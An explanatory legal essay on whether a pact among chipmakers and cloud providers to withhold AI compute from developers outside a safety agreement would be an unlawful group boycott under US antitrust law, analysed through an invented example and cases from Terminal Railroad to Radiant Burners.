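# Agreements to deny computing power to AI developers outside a safety pact under US group boycott law

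## What a compute boycott would be and which law it meets

A group boycott, also called a concerted refusal to deal, is an agreement among separate firms not to deal with someone, or to deal only on agreed conditions. The main US law on such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 antitrust statute that courts have applied to railways, news agencies and department stores, among others. Some plans for making the development of artificial intelligence (AI) safer would raise the question of whether Section 1 prohibits such agreements over computer chips.

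Compute means the specialised chips, and the rented time on them, that developers need to train and run AI models. Chipmakers sell the chips, and cloud providers buy them in bulk and rent out time on them. In a compute pact, chipmakers, cloud providers or both would agree to supply compute only to signatories, meaning developers who have accepted a set of safety terms. The pact would therefore be a group boycott of non-signatories. Most boycotters are worried about a price-cutter, whereas these would be worried about a catastrophe, but the text of Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not distinguish between motives.

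### Why a safety pact would need a hold on outsiders

Nicholas Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) lists safety agreements that developers can make, including joint testing of models, sharing of incident reports, common technical standards, and pauses in development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing incident reports is a small burden, but a pause delays participants while competitors outside the agreement can keep working. Felstead quotes a former OpenAI safety researcher as saying that even if one developer is careful, others "can still cut corners to catch up".

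Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that develops the Claude models, raises the same worry. Whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", and a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A company that paused alone would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint pause. A 2023 open letter provides a small piece of evidence on how developers respond to an unenforced request. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human existence, asked all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to the fact that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

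Signatories can bind each other by contract. They have no contract with a firm that never signed, so to reach that firm they need control over something it must buy. Compute is the obvious candidate. If AI systems become able to design their own successors, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on how much compute is available, or else on how fast the systems find more efficient algorithms. (The second possibility limits the sanction. A non-signatory with better algorithms needs fewer chips, so cutting off its supply might only delay it.)

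Supply is also concentrated in a few firms. Felstead notes the "near monopoly" of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company over advanced semiconductors, and the similar position of ASML in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is essential to making them. A handful of firms could therefore close most of the market to an outsider, which might make the sanction effective but would also interest antitrust lawyers.

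By the autumn of 2026, holding back AI development had support inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had called for common limits but conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Six companies had also signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices, including the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

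### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore prove that there was an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives the example of a purchasing manager whose supplier always delivers late, and who has heard that other companies have stopped buying from it. The manager may stop too, because a business can choose its own partners, as long as the decision is not part of an agreement with competitors. If competitors agree to refuse to deal with the supplier, that may be an illegal boycott, especially if together they have market power, which is the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing business.

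Section 1 does not apply to a supplier that turns a customer away on its own, because the supplier has not agreed with anyone to do so. Its refusal comes under Section 2 of the Act, which concerns monopolies, and a plaintiff suing under it has to overcome a firm's general freedom to choose its customers.

A group boycott claim requires an agreement, which creates a problem for anyone designing a compute pact. Felstead points out that the features that might make a pause effective (commitments, notices, verification, consequences for defectors) also establish the existence and terms of an agreement. The same is true of a ban on supply. Suppliers could leave less evidence for a plaintiff by keeping the ban vague and unenforced, but a non-signatory would then probably find someone willing to sell.

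Handing the decision to a new organisation may not avoid Section 1 either. In comments summarised in *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the agencies to treat every collaboration among competitors as concerted action under Section 1, even where the competitors have formed a single entity. Courts are free to disagree with this recommendation.

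### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Whether a restraint is unreasonable depends heavily on which of two tests the court applies. Under the per se rule, some kinds of agreement are unlawful without proof of harm, and the court does not consider their justification. *Federal Trade Commission's Current Enforcement Policies* lists naked price-fixing, bid-rigging, the allocation of markets or customers, and "certain types of boycotts". The Supreme Court has reasoned that price-fixing and output limits between competitors are so likely to harm competition that judges need not examine each instance. Much of the difficulty for a compute pact is that only some boycotts are per se unlawful, and the courts' view of which ones has changed over time.

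Other agreements get the rule of reason, in which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. That makes it sound like a single act of judgment. It is really a sequence of burdens:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect, such as higher prices or lower output.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a justification that itself helps competition.
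3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit.

*NCAA v. Alston*, a 2021 Supreme Court case on limits to what American colleges could give their athletes, followed this sequence. The trial court found that the colleges' association had used its power as a buyer to cap what athletes received, and that they would have received more without the limits. Proof of that effect moved the burden to the association to justify the limits (Hovenkamp 2021). At the third step, according to Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, a law firm's note on the case, the plaintiff has to show that the restraint is "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". Some courts had previously made defendants prove that they had chosen the least restrictive means available, but the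 Supreme Court rejected that approach because it had judges second-guessing business decisions. The change favours defendants, since suppliers who reached the third step would not have to prove that each of their safety terms was the least restrictive possible.

Courts rarely weigh harms against benefits in rule-of-reason cases. Lemley and Carrier (2025) report that they did so in 26 of 897 cases between June 1977 and February 2021, and in only one of the latest 180. The parties in a case about a compute pact would therefore probably argue more about what counts as a harm or benefit to competition than about how much each one weighs. The most likely harm is foreclosure, which means cutting a rival off from so much of a supply or market that it can no longer compete effectively.

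### Who agrees with whom, and for what

An agreement between competitors is horizontal and one between a supplier and its customer is vertical, a difference that can decide which legal test applies. American Express, for example, was sued over contract terms that stopped shops from steering their customers toward other payment cards. According to the California Lawyers Association's *Antitrust and Consumer Protection*, the Supreme Court classed those terms as vertical because they were between businesses at different levels of distribution, and so applied the rule of reason. Horizontal agreements are more likely to be condemned per se, although Felstead notes that most of them are also judged under the rule of reason.

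Some arrangements are both vertical and horizontal. The FTC's guidance describes a case against a large toy retailer that got several toymakers each to promise not to sell some of their toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each agreement was vertical, between a retailer and its supplier, but the toymakers competed with each other and the retailer competed with the clubs. The American Antitrust Institute wants the agencies to specify that collaborations with both elements may fall under the per se rule, and that officials may examine them for exclusion of rivals as well as collusion.

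The purpose of a restriction matters too. An ancillary restraint is reasonably needed to make a legitimate joint project work, while a naked restraint serves no such project. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) describes compute pooling as one of the collaborations that are spreading because of high costs. Suppose that four developers pool their chips to run safety tests. A rule that members may use the pool only for testing is ancillary to it. If the four also agreed that nobody should rent chips to a fifth developer, that agreement would have no obvious connection with the pool, and a court could well call it naked. A compute pact is harder to classify. Its supporters would argue that the refusal to supply is what makes the safety terms hold, and its opponents would reply that developers can keep to safety terms without denying chips to anyone else.

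Another dispute is whether benefits in one market can justify harm to competition in another. The American Antitrust Institute takes the view that they cannot, under either the doctrine of ancillary restraints or the rule of reason, and asks the agencies to make this clear for ancillary restraints. On that reading, suppliers could not easily defend a loss of competition in compute by pointing to gains in other markets.

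Official guidance currently offers little help. For more than two decades, the Department of Justice and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) explained how the two agencies would examine joint projects. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and on 23 February 2026 asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), a reply to that request from the think tank ITIF. Even in force, the old guidelines would not have settled much here, because they expressly left aside a collaboration's effects on rivals outside it and said only that the agencies might act on such effects.

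### Who can sue, and for how much

The Department of Justice enforces the Sherman Act in the courts, and only it can bring criminal charges. The FTC relies mainly on its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition", and lists group boycotts in its guidance among the practices it pursues.

A supplier might have more to fear from a lawsuit by the firm it turned away. Under *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, anyone injured "in his business or property" by an antitrust violation may sue in federal court and recover three times the damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. A developer that proved losses of $200 million from an unlawful boycott would collect $600 million in damages. It has four years to bring the claim. It can also ask for an injunction, which a developer without chips may well want more than the money.

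The federal government can also recover triple damages when a violation injures its own business or property, for instance as a customer. State attorneys general can sue for damages on behalf of their residents. Felstead stresses that a federal decision not to pursue a case does not bind these state officials, and that class actions may follow. An assurance from federal enforcers would therefore only partly protect a compute pact.

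Felstead explains that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and the ventures face actual instead of triple damages. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so a pact built around withholding supply would have trouble qualifying.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. Its firms do not exist, and its figures describe no real market.

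Chipmakers N and M make 90% of the AI chips that cloud companies rent out. Three cloud companies, X, Y and Z, hold 65% of rentable compute. Five developers have signed a safety pact, and X, Y and Z own all or part of two of those developers. Startup S, another AI developer, rejects one audit term in the pact. Suppliers then deny it computing power.

The overlap in ownership will matter because a cloud with a stake in a signatory is both a possible supplier to S and, through that stake, its competitor. It will also matter how much compute S could still get. If only X, Y and Z refused to supply it, S could try the smaller clouds, which hold the other 35%. But those clouds rely largely on N and M for chips. Counting all chips as equal, other makers account for 10% of the total, so even if every one of their chips were in a smaller cloud, about 25 of those 35 percentage points would still run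 on chips from N and M. Over time, the two chipmakers could close off much of the smaller clouds' compute to S by selling only to clouds that also refuse S.

The refusal could come about in four ways:

- (A) The signatory developers press the suppliers to cut S off.
- (B) The suppliers agree among themselves to cut S off.
- (C) A jointly run body certifies developers, and the suppliers agree to serve only the certified ones.
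- (D) A body publishes criteria, and each supplier decides alone whether to deal with a developer that does not meet them.

S might be equally short of chips under any of the four versions, which differ in who has agreed with whom. In version A, the pressure comes from customers, much as it did in the toy retailer's case. Any agreement with a supplier is vertical, though the five developers may also have agreed with each other to apply that pressure. In version B, the agreement is horizontal between N and M and also among the three clouds. Version C has the same agreement among suppliers, but the certifying body chooses whom to exclude. Version D has, on its face, no agreement among suppliers, but if five suppliers read the same criteria and separately turned S away, it would look to S much as if they had agreed to do so.

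## 1912 to 1945: joint control of something rivals need

Between 1912 and 1945 the Supreme Court decided three cases in which a group of firms controlled something outsiders needed and set the conditions for getting it. The groups were railroads, dress manufacturers and newspapers. All of them lost, but only the dress manufacturers had to give up their scheme entirely. The railroads and newspapers could keep their joint enterprises if they changed the rules for admitting others. The organisers of a compute pact would much prefer that outcome, so it matters why the Court treated the dress manufacturers differently.

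### Railroad terminals at St. Louis

At the start of the twentieth century, 24 railroad lines met at St. Louis and none ran through it. About half of them ended on the Illinois side of the Mississippi, and the river was so large that each railroad could not afford to build its own bridge. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) describes three ways across that were independent for a time: the Eads Bridge, the Merchants' Bridge, and the Wiggins Ferry Company, whose boats carried railway cars. Both bridges accepted any railroad that paid the toll. But trains could reach them only over short connecting tracks owned by separate terminal companies, so a railroad that could not reach an agreement with those companies could not use the bridges.

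In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and a group of railroads set up the Terminal Railroad Association to buy these companies and run them as one system. It began with the Eads Bridge and its connections. Congress had tried to keep the Merchants' Bridge independent by barring shareholders in other bridge companies from owning its stock. It later dropped the rule, and the Association soon controlled that bridge too. The Association acquired the ferry company last. The Rock Island railroad wanted its own way into the city and started buying the ferry's shares, and the Association's owners bid against it, driving the price far above normal. They settled by making Rock Island a co-owner of the whole system. By the time the government sued, 14 railroads owned every practical route into the city and across the river.

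Another railroad could join the owners only if every director agreed, and each owner chose one director, so each had a veto. The Association's lawyers replied that it charged outsiders the same as its owners and that no railroad would now be excluded. The Court seems to have accepted the point about charges, but it found nothing in the contracts that entitled an outsider to equal treatment. Suppliers in a compute pact who promised to treat applicants fairly but kept the right to stop doing so would be open to the same criticism.

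The Court reasoned that companies may ordinarily combine to own terminals for their exclusive use, because an outside company that dislikes their terms can build its own. The river and hills at St. Louis made that impossible, so the Court looked at how much the group controlled, how it had gained control and how it used that control. The owners had promised to send all their river-crossing traffic through the Association forever, and since they controlled about a third of the railroad mileage in the United States, nobody had much reason to build a competing route. The Association also added a special charge to most traffic that crossed the river from within about 100 miles, but exempted traffic from East St. Louis, on the Illinois bank, which put manufacturers in St. Louis at a disadvantage.

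The government asked the Court to split the Association back into three systems. The Court instead gave the railroads 90 days to submit a plan for reorganising it. The plan had to let any existing or future railroad become a joint owner on "just and reasonable terms" that put it on an equal footing with the current owners. Railroads that did not want to own a share had to be able to use the terminals at a cost as close as possible to the owners' cost. The plan also had to leave the owners free to use other routes and have the trial court settle disputes about terms. If the parties could not agree on a suitable plan, the Association would be split into the three systems.

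The Court preferred this remedy because it thought the public gained a great deal from unified terminals. According to a Missouri decision it quoted, St. Louis would be "cut to pieces" by tracks if every railroad built its own way into the city. The arrangement was unlawful because some of the railroads that needed the terminals controlled them and the others had no say. A court could correct that and keep the savings from unified terminals. The Court said the Association would not have been an illegal restraint if it had really been the "impartial agent of every line" that had to use it.

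Keeping the terminals open took a lot of supervision. The government filed its complaint in 1905. In 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court had to explain its earlier decision and modify the decree so that the Association could carry freight that began and ended on its own lines. In 1924 the Court was hearing another appeal in the case.

### The dress manufacturers' boycott

When makers of expensive dresses brought out a new design in the 1930s, other manufacturers soon sold copies, usually for less. The original designs had neither patents nor copyrights, and their makers conceded that existing legislation did not protect them. They formed the Fashion Originators' Guild of America and agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies of members' designs. The FTC ordered them to stop, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941).

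The Guild had 176 garment manufacturers as members. In 1936, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, they sold more than 38% of women's garments wholesaling at $6.75 or more, and more than 60% of those at $10.75 or more. These shares were well short of a monopoly, but most shops needed to stock some of the members' dresses. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supply.

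The Guild enforced its rules thoroughly. It registered its members' designs and sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies. Its trial and appeal tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy. It sent manufacturers white cards naming the shops that cooperated and red cards naming those that did not. It audited members' books and fined those who sold to red-carded shops. One member paid $1,500, and the Guild announced that the next fine would be $5,000.

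Some textile manufacturers joined in and agreed to sell cloth only to dress manufacturers who sold only to cooperating shops. A dress manufacturer who sold to other shops therefore risked losing its supply of cloth. In the worked example, chipmakers N and M could similarly refuse to sell chips to a cloud company that kept renting compute to startup S.

The Guild argued that it had not fixed prices, limited output or lowered quality. The Court answered that antitrust law also covers other kinds of harm, and that a combination can violate it by tending towards monopoly without achieving a complete one. The Guild also wanted to prove that its boycott was reasonable and necessary because copying devastated manufacturers, workers, shops and customers. The Commission had declined to hear much of this evidence, and the Court agreed with that decision. Proof that copying did harm would not have changed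 the Court's view that the members had set out to destroy a competing way of making and selling dresses, and had the power to coerce those who took part in it.

It also did not matter whether copying was a legal wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court said that was a question for state law, and that even if every state prohibited copying, private firms could not suppress it by restraining interstate commerce in violation of federal law. *When fashion sought to protect itself through private collective action* (2018), a blog post on the case, points out that the Court never considered whether the Guild had a property right in its designs, only whether it had organised a boycott among competitors.

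This is bad news for a compute pact, whose supporters would want to show that a non-signatory was behaving dangerously. On the obvious reading of the Guild case, a court need not consider such evidence. There are some grounds for a narrower reading. The Court was reviewing an order under the FTC's own statute, although it also held that the whole scheme conflicted with the policy of the Sherman Act. The Guild had a direct commercial interest in getting rid of cheaper dresses. It also limited discounts and the days when shops could hold special sales, rules that had little to do with copying and made it look more like a general cartel. But the law review note *Trade Restraints* records that the decision was unanimous, and in *Klor's* (1959) the Court went further in condemning boycotts without inquiring into harm.

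### The objection to private government

The Court also objected that the Guild was an "extra-governmental agency" that made rules for interstate commerce and ran its own tribunals to identify and punish violations. This, the Court said, trespassed on the power of Congress. It repeated the objection four years later in *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945).

The Guild's members had no legal protection for their designs, so they gave themselves an equivalent right and enforced it against shops and copyists who had never consented to it, except under threat. Accused shops could not expect a neutral judge, because the tribunals belonged to the Guild, whose members would profit from a finding against the shops. An ordinary law against copying would have come from elected legislators and left disputes to the courts.

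A compute pact might be more neutral, because the body that certified developers could be independent of the signatories and have no financial stake in its decisions. That would reduce the risk of biased judgments but would not settle whether the body has the authority to make rules. If no statute requires developers to accept an audit, and a private body arranges for suppliers to cut off those who refuse, that body has in effect made a rule for the industry and set a penalty for breaking it. The Court's wording covers this whether or not the rule is good.

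### How a newspaper joined the Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP) is the closest of the three to a pact with admission criteria, because it was a useful joint enterprise and published its conditions for joining. It was a non-profit cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers, which shared the cost of gathering news and exchanged their local reports. In its 1942 complaint, *United States of America v. The Associated Press*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that no daily newspaper could survive without a news agency, since none could afford to cover the whole world by itself, and that the country had only three such agencies.

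AP supplied its reports only to members, and members promised not to supply their local news to anyone outside AP before publication. Of the 1,803 English-language dailies in the United States, 1,179 were under these obligations, and they had about 83% of total circulation.

Joining the Associated Press was harder for an applicant whose competitor was already a member. An earlier Associated Press, incorporated in Illinois, had let every member veto the admission of local competitors. When the Illinois Supreme Court found that this restrained trade, the organisation re-formed in New York and replaced the veto with a right of protest, which four-fifths of the members could overrule. In 1942, after complaints had led to a federal investigation, AP lowered the threshold to a simple majority.

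By then, if no member published in the applicant's city and "field" (morning, evening or Sunday), the directors could admit it without charge. If a competing member objected, the applicant had to:

- win a majority vote of the members;
- pay 10% of everything that AP had collected since October 1900 from members in the same city and field;
- give up exclusive rights to any other news service, and arrange for its competitors to get that service on the same terms if they asked.

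According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the payment came to $1,432,142.73 for a morning paper in New York and $416,631.90 for one in Chicago. An evening paper would have paid $1,095,003.21 in New York and $595,772.31 in Chicago. The trial court's opinion, *United States v. Associated Press* (S.D.N.Y. 1943), gives lower figures, such as $824,333.82 for a New York morning paper and $334,250.46 for a Chicago one. Neither opinion explains the difference.

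The payment went to the applicant's competitors. AP described it as the price of a share in the cooperative's assets. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the trial court, answered that applicants without local competitors got the same share for free, and that AP had not calculated the 10% from the value of the assets. The payment was at least partly compensation to existing members for facing a stronger competitor.

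The majority vote did not reassure Hand either. Most members had no direct stake in any one application, but each knew that one of its own competitors might apply some day and that it would then want the others' support. Members would therefore tend to help each other keep competitors out. The same could happen in a compute pact if signatories voted on which developers to admit.

Of the 64 American morning papers with a circulation above 50,000, only the *Chicago Sun* was outside AP, which it had never succeeded in joining. The publisher of the *Chicago Tribune*, an AP member in the same city, was a defendant and brought its own appeal. The *Sun* was evidence for both sides, though, because by July 1942 it had a circulation of 327,000, and more than 400,000 on Sundays, which made it hard to argue that a newspaper could not survive without AP.

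AP also had serious competitors. United Press had 981 domestic subscribers and International News Service had 338 newspapers, against AP's 1,247 domestic members. The two rivals and their affiliates together spent over $5 million more than AP in 1942. AP's papers had 96% of morning circulation and United Press's had 64%, with many papers taking both services. The rivals had restrictive contracts of their own, under which a newcomer might have to pay an existing subscriber to get the service. In 26 cities the established papers had contracts with all three agencies, so a new paper would have had to pay its competitors for access to any of them.

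### The majority and the concurrences

The trial court had decided the case without a trial, on undisputed facts, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed by five votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the by-laws were unlawful restraints on their face, regardless of their effect so far. A compute pact could face the same kind of ruling, because its published terms would be the main evidence of what it did.

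AP argued mainly that owners may choose whom they sell to. Black accepted this for a single owner, but AP's members were independent businesses that had pooled their power over news and used it to reduce their competitors' opportunities to buy. The resulting advantage came from the combination, not from any member's own enterprise.

Black also rejected the idea that AP's reports had to be indispensable before the law applied. It was enough that a paper without them was more than likely to be at a disadvantage. So S would not have to prove that it could find no chips anywhere. And if AP's members had other purposes besides limiting competition, those would not excuse them. Black quoted an earlier decision that the Sherman Act cannot "be evaded by good motives". (He was not dealing with a safety argument, but the sentence would probably appear in any brief against a compute pact.)

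AP said applying the Act to it would violate freedom of the press. Black replied that the First Amendment protects the freedom to publish, not the freedom to combine to stop others from publishing.

Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but relied mostly on Hand's reasoning. He said that whether a restraint is unreasonable depends on its significance in the particular industry, and that a free press is essential to democracy. He wrote that "truth and understanding are not wares like peanuts or potatoes." On that view, the existence of other agencies was irrelevant, because the public had an interest in many papers each having access to many sources. Hand had said that for ordinary goods such as steel or machinery, it would be "a nice question" whether the handicap to outsiders should outweigh the members' claim to the fruits of their work. Chips are more like steel than news, so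 S would find Black's opinion much more useful than Frankfurter's or Hand's.

Justice William Douglas joined Black's opinion but wrote separately to stress how narrow the decision was. It required AP to stop discriminating against its members' competitors, but not to serve every applicant. If AP later froze its membership at a fixed size, he wrote, that would raise quite different problems.

### The dissents

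Justice Owen Roberts, joined by Chief Justice Harlan Stone, thought that AP's members were just keeping what they had paid to produce. Outsiders could not get AP's reports, but they could send their own reporters to get the news. Nobody had identified a newspaper that had failed to start or had closed because it lacked AP. Roberts complained that he could not tell which theory of illegality the majority had adopted. He suspected that it had in effect made AP a public utility with a duty to serve everyone, which he thought only a legislature should do. He called this "government-by-injunction" and predicted that every future refusal would end up in court.

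Some of Roberts's objections are persuasive. The majority cited very little evidence of actual harm, and the later history of the St. Louis terminals suggests that he was right to worry about supervision. But his argument about property depends on the members having jointly produced what they kept to themselves. Chipmakers and cloud providers would be withholding products that each makes or rents out separately and would otherwise supply to S.

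Justice Frank Murphy would have sent the case back for a fuller examination of the facts. He thought a cooperative could lawfully protect an advantage it had earned, unless there was also something like monopoly, price fixing or coercion. In his view the Guild was different because it had organised a boycott to force others to change how they did business. He said AP would break the law if it used its by-laws to coerce newspapers into joining. A compute pact is meant to put very similar pressure on developers, so even the judges more sympathetic to AP would probably have seen a problem with it.

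### What the decree allowed

The trial court's order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *U.S. vs. The Associated Press, et al* (1944), cancelled the existing admission rules. It left AP free to adopt new by-laws "which will restrict admission", subject to two conditions:

1. Members in the applicant's own city and field could have no power to impose conditions on its admission, or to waive them.
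2. The by-laws had to declare that AP would not take into account how admission would affect the applicant's ability to compete with those members.

AP could therefore still have criteria and still turn newspapers away. What it could not do was weigh an applicant's competition with existing members. Hand declined to list the conditions that AP might impose, although he remarked that AP would be no monopoly if it were open to all who wanted the service, "could pay for it, and were fit to use it". That suggests room for tests of payment and fitness, but it is a remark in an opinion and not a term of the order. (Whether safety criteria for compute could be drafted to fit these conditions is a later question.)

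The Supreme Court approved the order but read it slightly more broadly, as requiring AP to furnish its news to members' competitors "without discrimination through By-Laws controlling membership, or otherwise". Because of the words "or otherwise", a rule that never mentioned competition but in practice kept out only competitors might fail even if it satisfied the two written conditions. AP objected that nobody could know what members were thinking when they voted. Hand had conceded that members might ignore the new declaration in practice, but he would not assume that they would, and the Supreme Court agreed.

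The order also suspended the rules that kept AP's news from non-members, along with an exclusive exchange agreement with the Canadian Press. Hand thought these ancillary restraints would have been valid by themselves, because they reasonably protected a joint service whose product loses its value once others have published it. They were unlawful only in combination with the unfair admission rules. AP amended its by-laws in November 1945, and two months later the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York lifted the suspension in its *Modification of Judgment* (1946). AP could again refuse to supply non-members, because its members' competitors now had a fairer way to join.

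### Banning the refusal or opening the facility

The Guild was ordered to stop its boycott, while the railroads and AP were ordered to open their joint operations to outsiders. The operations in St. Louis and at AP benefited the public, and a court could remove the unfair terms of entry without destroying them. The Guild's members already made their dresses separately. They acted together mainly to refuse sales and enforce that refusal, so ending the boycott left little that a court might want to open to outsiders.

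By that measure, a bare agreement among chipmakers looks more like the Guild. The chipmakers have no shared terminal or pool of news to admit S to, so a court would most likely order each supplier to resume making its own decisions. Suppliers would have a better claim to the other remedy if they had built something together, such as a testing facility or a computing cluster, and S wanted to use it.

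Open terms would not necessarily have made the Guild's boycott lawful, either. As far as the opinion shows, an ordinary shop could get onto a white card by agreeing to stop selling copies. Nearly every shop could meet that condition, but it was still unlawful because meeting it meant giving up a form of competition that the members disliked. AP's fault was to charge newspapers for being competitors, which it could correct by judging them on something else. S objects to one audit term. If that term only checks for dangerous behaviour, suppliers could compare it to a test of fitness to use AP's service. If complying would force S to abandon a cheaper or faster way of building models that competes with the signatories' own, S could say that the signatories were demanding what the Guild had demanded of the shops.

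## 1959 to 1966: boycotts condemned without inquiry into harm

When the Supreme Court ruled against the dress manufacturers in 1941, it recorded how much of the market they held. In four more boycott cases between 1959 and 1966, it paid very little attention to market shares or to whether customers had lost anything. These decisions don't establish that every group boycott is illegal per se, mostly because the defendants either gave no good reason for the boycott or never got as far as presenting one. Lawyers often summarize them that way, though, and startup S's lawyers would certainly do so.

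### The appliance shop on Mission Street

George Klor started an appliance shop on Mission Street in San Francisco, next door to a branch of Broadway-Hale, a department store chain that also sold radios, televisions and refrigerators. In *Klor's, Inc. v. Broadway-Hale Stores, Inc.* (1959), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Klor's company alleged that the chain had used its buying power to get ten national manufacturers and their distributors to agree, with the chain and among themselves, to refuse Klor's their products or to supply them only on very unfavourable terms and at worse prices than other shops paid. The manufacturers included General Electric, RCA, Whirlpool and Zenith.

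The defendants did not dispute any of this. They asked the trial court to dismiss the case, arguing that the public was no worse off even if the allegations were true. They filed sworn statements that hundreds of other shops in the area sold household appliances, some within a few blocks of Klor's, and that these shops stocked many competing brands, including those, such as Zenith, that Klor's could not get. The trial judge called the dispute a "purely private quarrel" and ruled for the defendants. The appeals court agreed because nobody had claimed that the boycott affected the price, quantity or quality of appliances available to the public.

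The Supreme Court rejected this argument without a dissent, though it is a fairly good one if the only purpose of antitrust law is to protect customers. Justice Black, who had also written the Associated Press opinion, reasoned that the Sherman Act forbids some classes of restraint because of their "nature or character". For those classes, Congress had already decided what counts as public harm, so courts should not ask whether a particular restraint had done any. Group boycotts, he wrote, had long been in the forbidden category, and courts had condemned them even when they lowered prices or temporarily stimulated competition, so the number of other shops was irrelevant.

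The small size of Klor's did not matter either, because Black thought a monopoly could grow by eliminating small businesses one at a time as surely as by driving them out in large groups. He also counted the suppliers' loss of freedom as part of the harm, because the agreement stopped each of them from selling to Klor's on the same terms as to Broadway-Hale.

S is also a single small firm, and if it disappeared, customers could still choose among the five signatories and any other developers. A court that put the compute pact in the same category as the boycott of Klor's would not consider either point.

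### What Klor's left undecided

The defendants in Klor's never explained why they had stopped supplying the store. The opinion records no claim that, for example, it did not pay its bills or repaired appliances badly. When Black wrote that boycotts "have not been saved by allegations that they were reasonable", he was describing earlier cases, including the dress manufacturers'. The defendants in Klor's had argued only that their boycott was harmless, and nobody had asked the Court to find it reasonable.

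The Court held that the allegations, if proved, would be a violation and that the sworn statements were no defence. It did not find that a boycott had taken place, and it sent the case back for trial. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with that result but not with Black's opinion. He said only that Klor's had alleged enough to go to trial, and that the defendants' evidence might not be a defence, depending on what Klor's could prove. Those two points would have been enough to decide the case.

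Black distinguished the boycott in Klor's from a single trader refusing to deal with another, and from a manufacturer and a dealer agreeing to an exclusive distributorship. So Klor's would not help S much if chipmaker N decided by itself not to sell to S.

The pact's supporters might be more interested in a footnote about *Apex Hosiery*, an earlier case that seemed to require an effect on market prices. The appeals court had relied heavily on it. Black replied that the defendant in that case was a labour union, and that the Sherman Act is aimed mainly at combinations with commercial objectives. Suppliers could argue that preventing a catastrophe is not a commercial objective. But Black was describing organisations that normally have non-commercial objectives, and a chipmaker is not one of them, even when it acts for the public good.

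### A gas burner without a seal of approval

Of the four cases, *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) is the most similar to a compute pact, because a trade body judged products partly on safety and suppliers withheld something that unapproved products needed. Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested burners for safety, utility and durability, and put a "seal of approval" on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice and did not get the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether its complaint described an antitrust violation.

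Two of the ten members were gas utilities, two were pipeline companies, and the other six made gas burners. According to Radiant Burners' *Second Amended Complaint* (1958), the association had laboratories in Cleveland and Los Angeles, and a committee decided which burners to approve. The two utilities and the burner manufacturers, some of which competed with Radiant, were or had been represented on that committee. The complaint alleged that the tests did not follow valid and unvarying objective standards, so the association could pass or fail a burner arbitrarily.

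A burner can sell without a seal if buyers do not care about seals. Radiant alleged that the association and its utilities had made sure that they would care:

- The utilities refused to provide gas for unapproved burners.
- They withdrew authorisation from dealers who sold such burners.
- They and the association circulated false reports that unapproved appliances were unsafe, unreliable or not durable.
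- The utilities steered customers towards approved products, and displayed only those in their offices.
- The association and the utilities got towns to pass ordinances that required the seal.

The refusal to provide gas mattered most, because each utility had a monopoly in its area and a household it turned away could not get gas from a competitor. The utilities refused gas to Radiant's customers, not to Radiant itself, which did not need to buy gas from them. The closest equivalent in AI would be a cloud company that rents computing time to a bank on condition that the bank does not use it to run S's models. A compute pact would usually be more direct, because S itself would be the customer.

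Radiant argued that its burner was safer than the approved ones. It said that in some approved burners, one part of the pilot flame lit the gas and another part controlled the valve that let the gas in. If carbon clogged the first part while the second kept burning, gas would fill the chamber and explode. Radiant's burner used a single flame for both jobs. It also had ceramic openings, which could not corrode as metal ones did. The company said that it and its predecessors had made more than 3,000 of these burners since 1937 and that none had exploded. It also claimed that heating the same space with an approved burner cost 50% more in gas.

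These were untested claims in a lawsuit, but they show how a safety standard can go wrong even when no one is openly hostile to a competitor. A committee that knows metal burners well may find it hard to judge a ceramic one. S might make a similar complaint about an audit designed around the signatories' way of building models.

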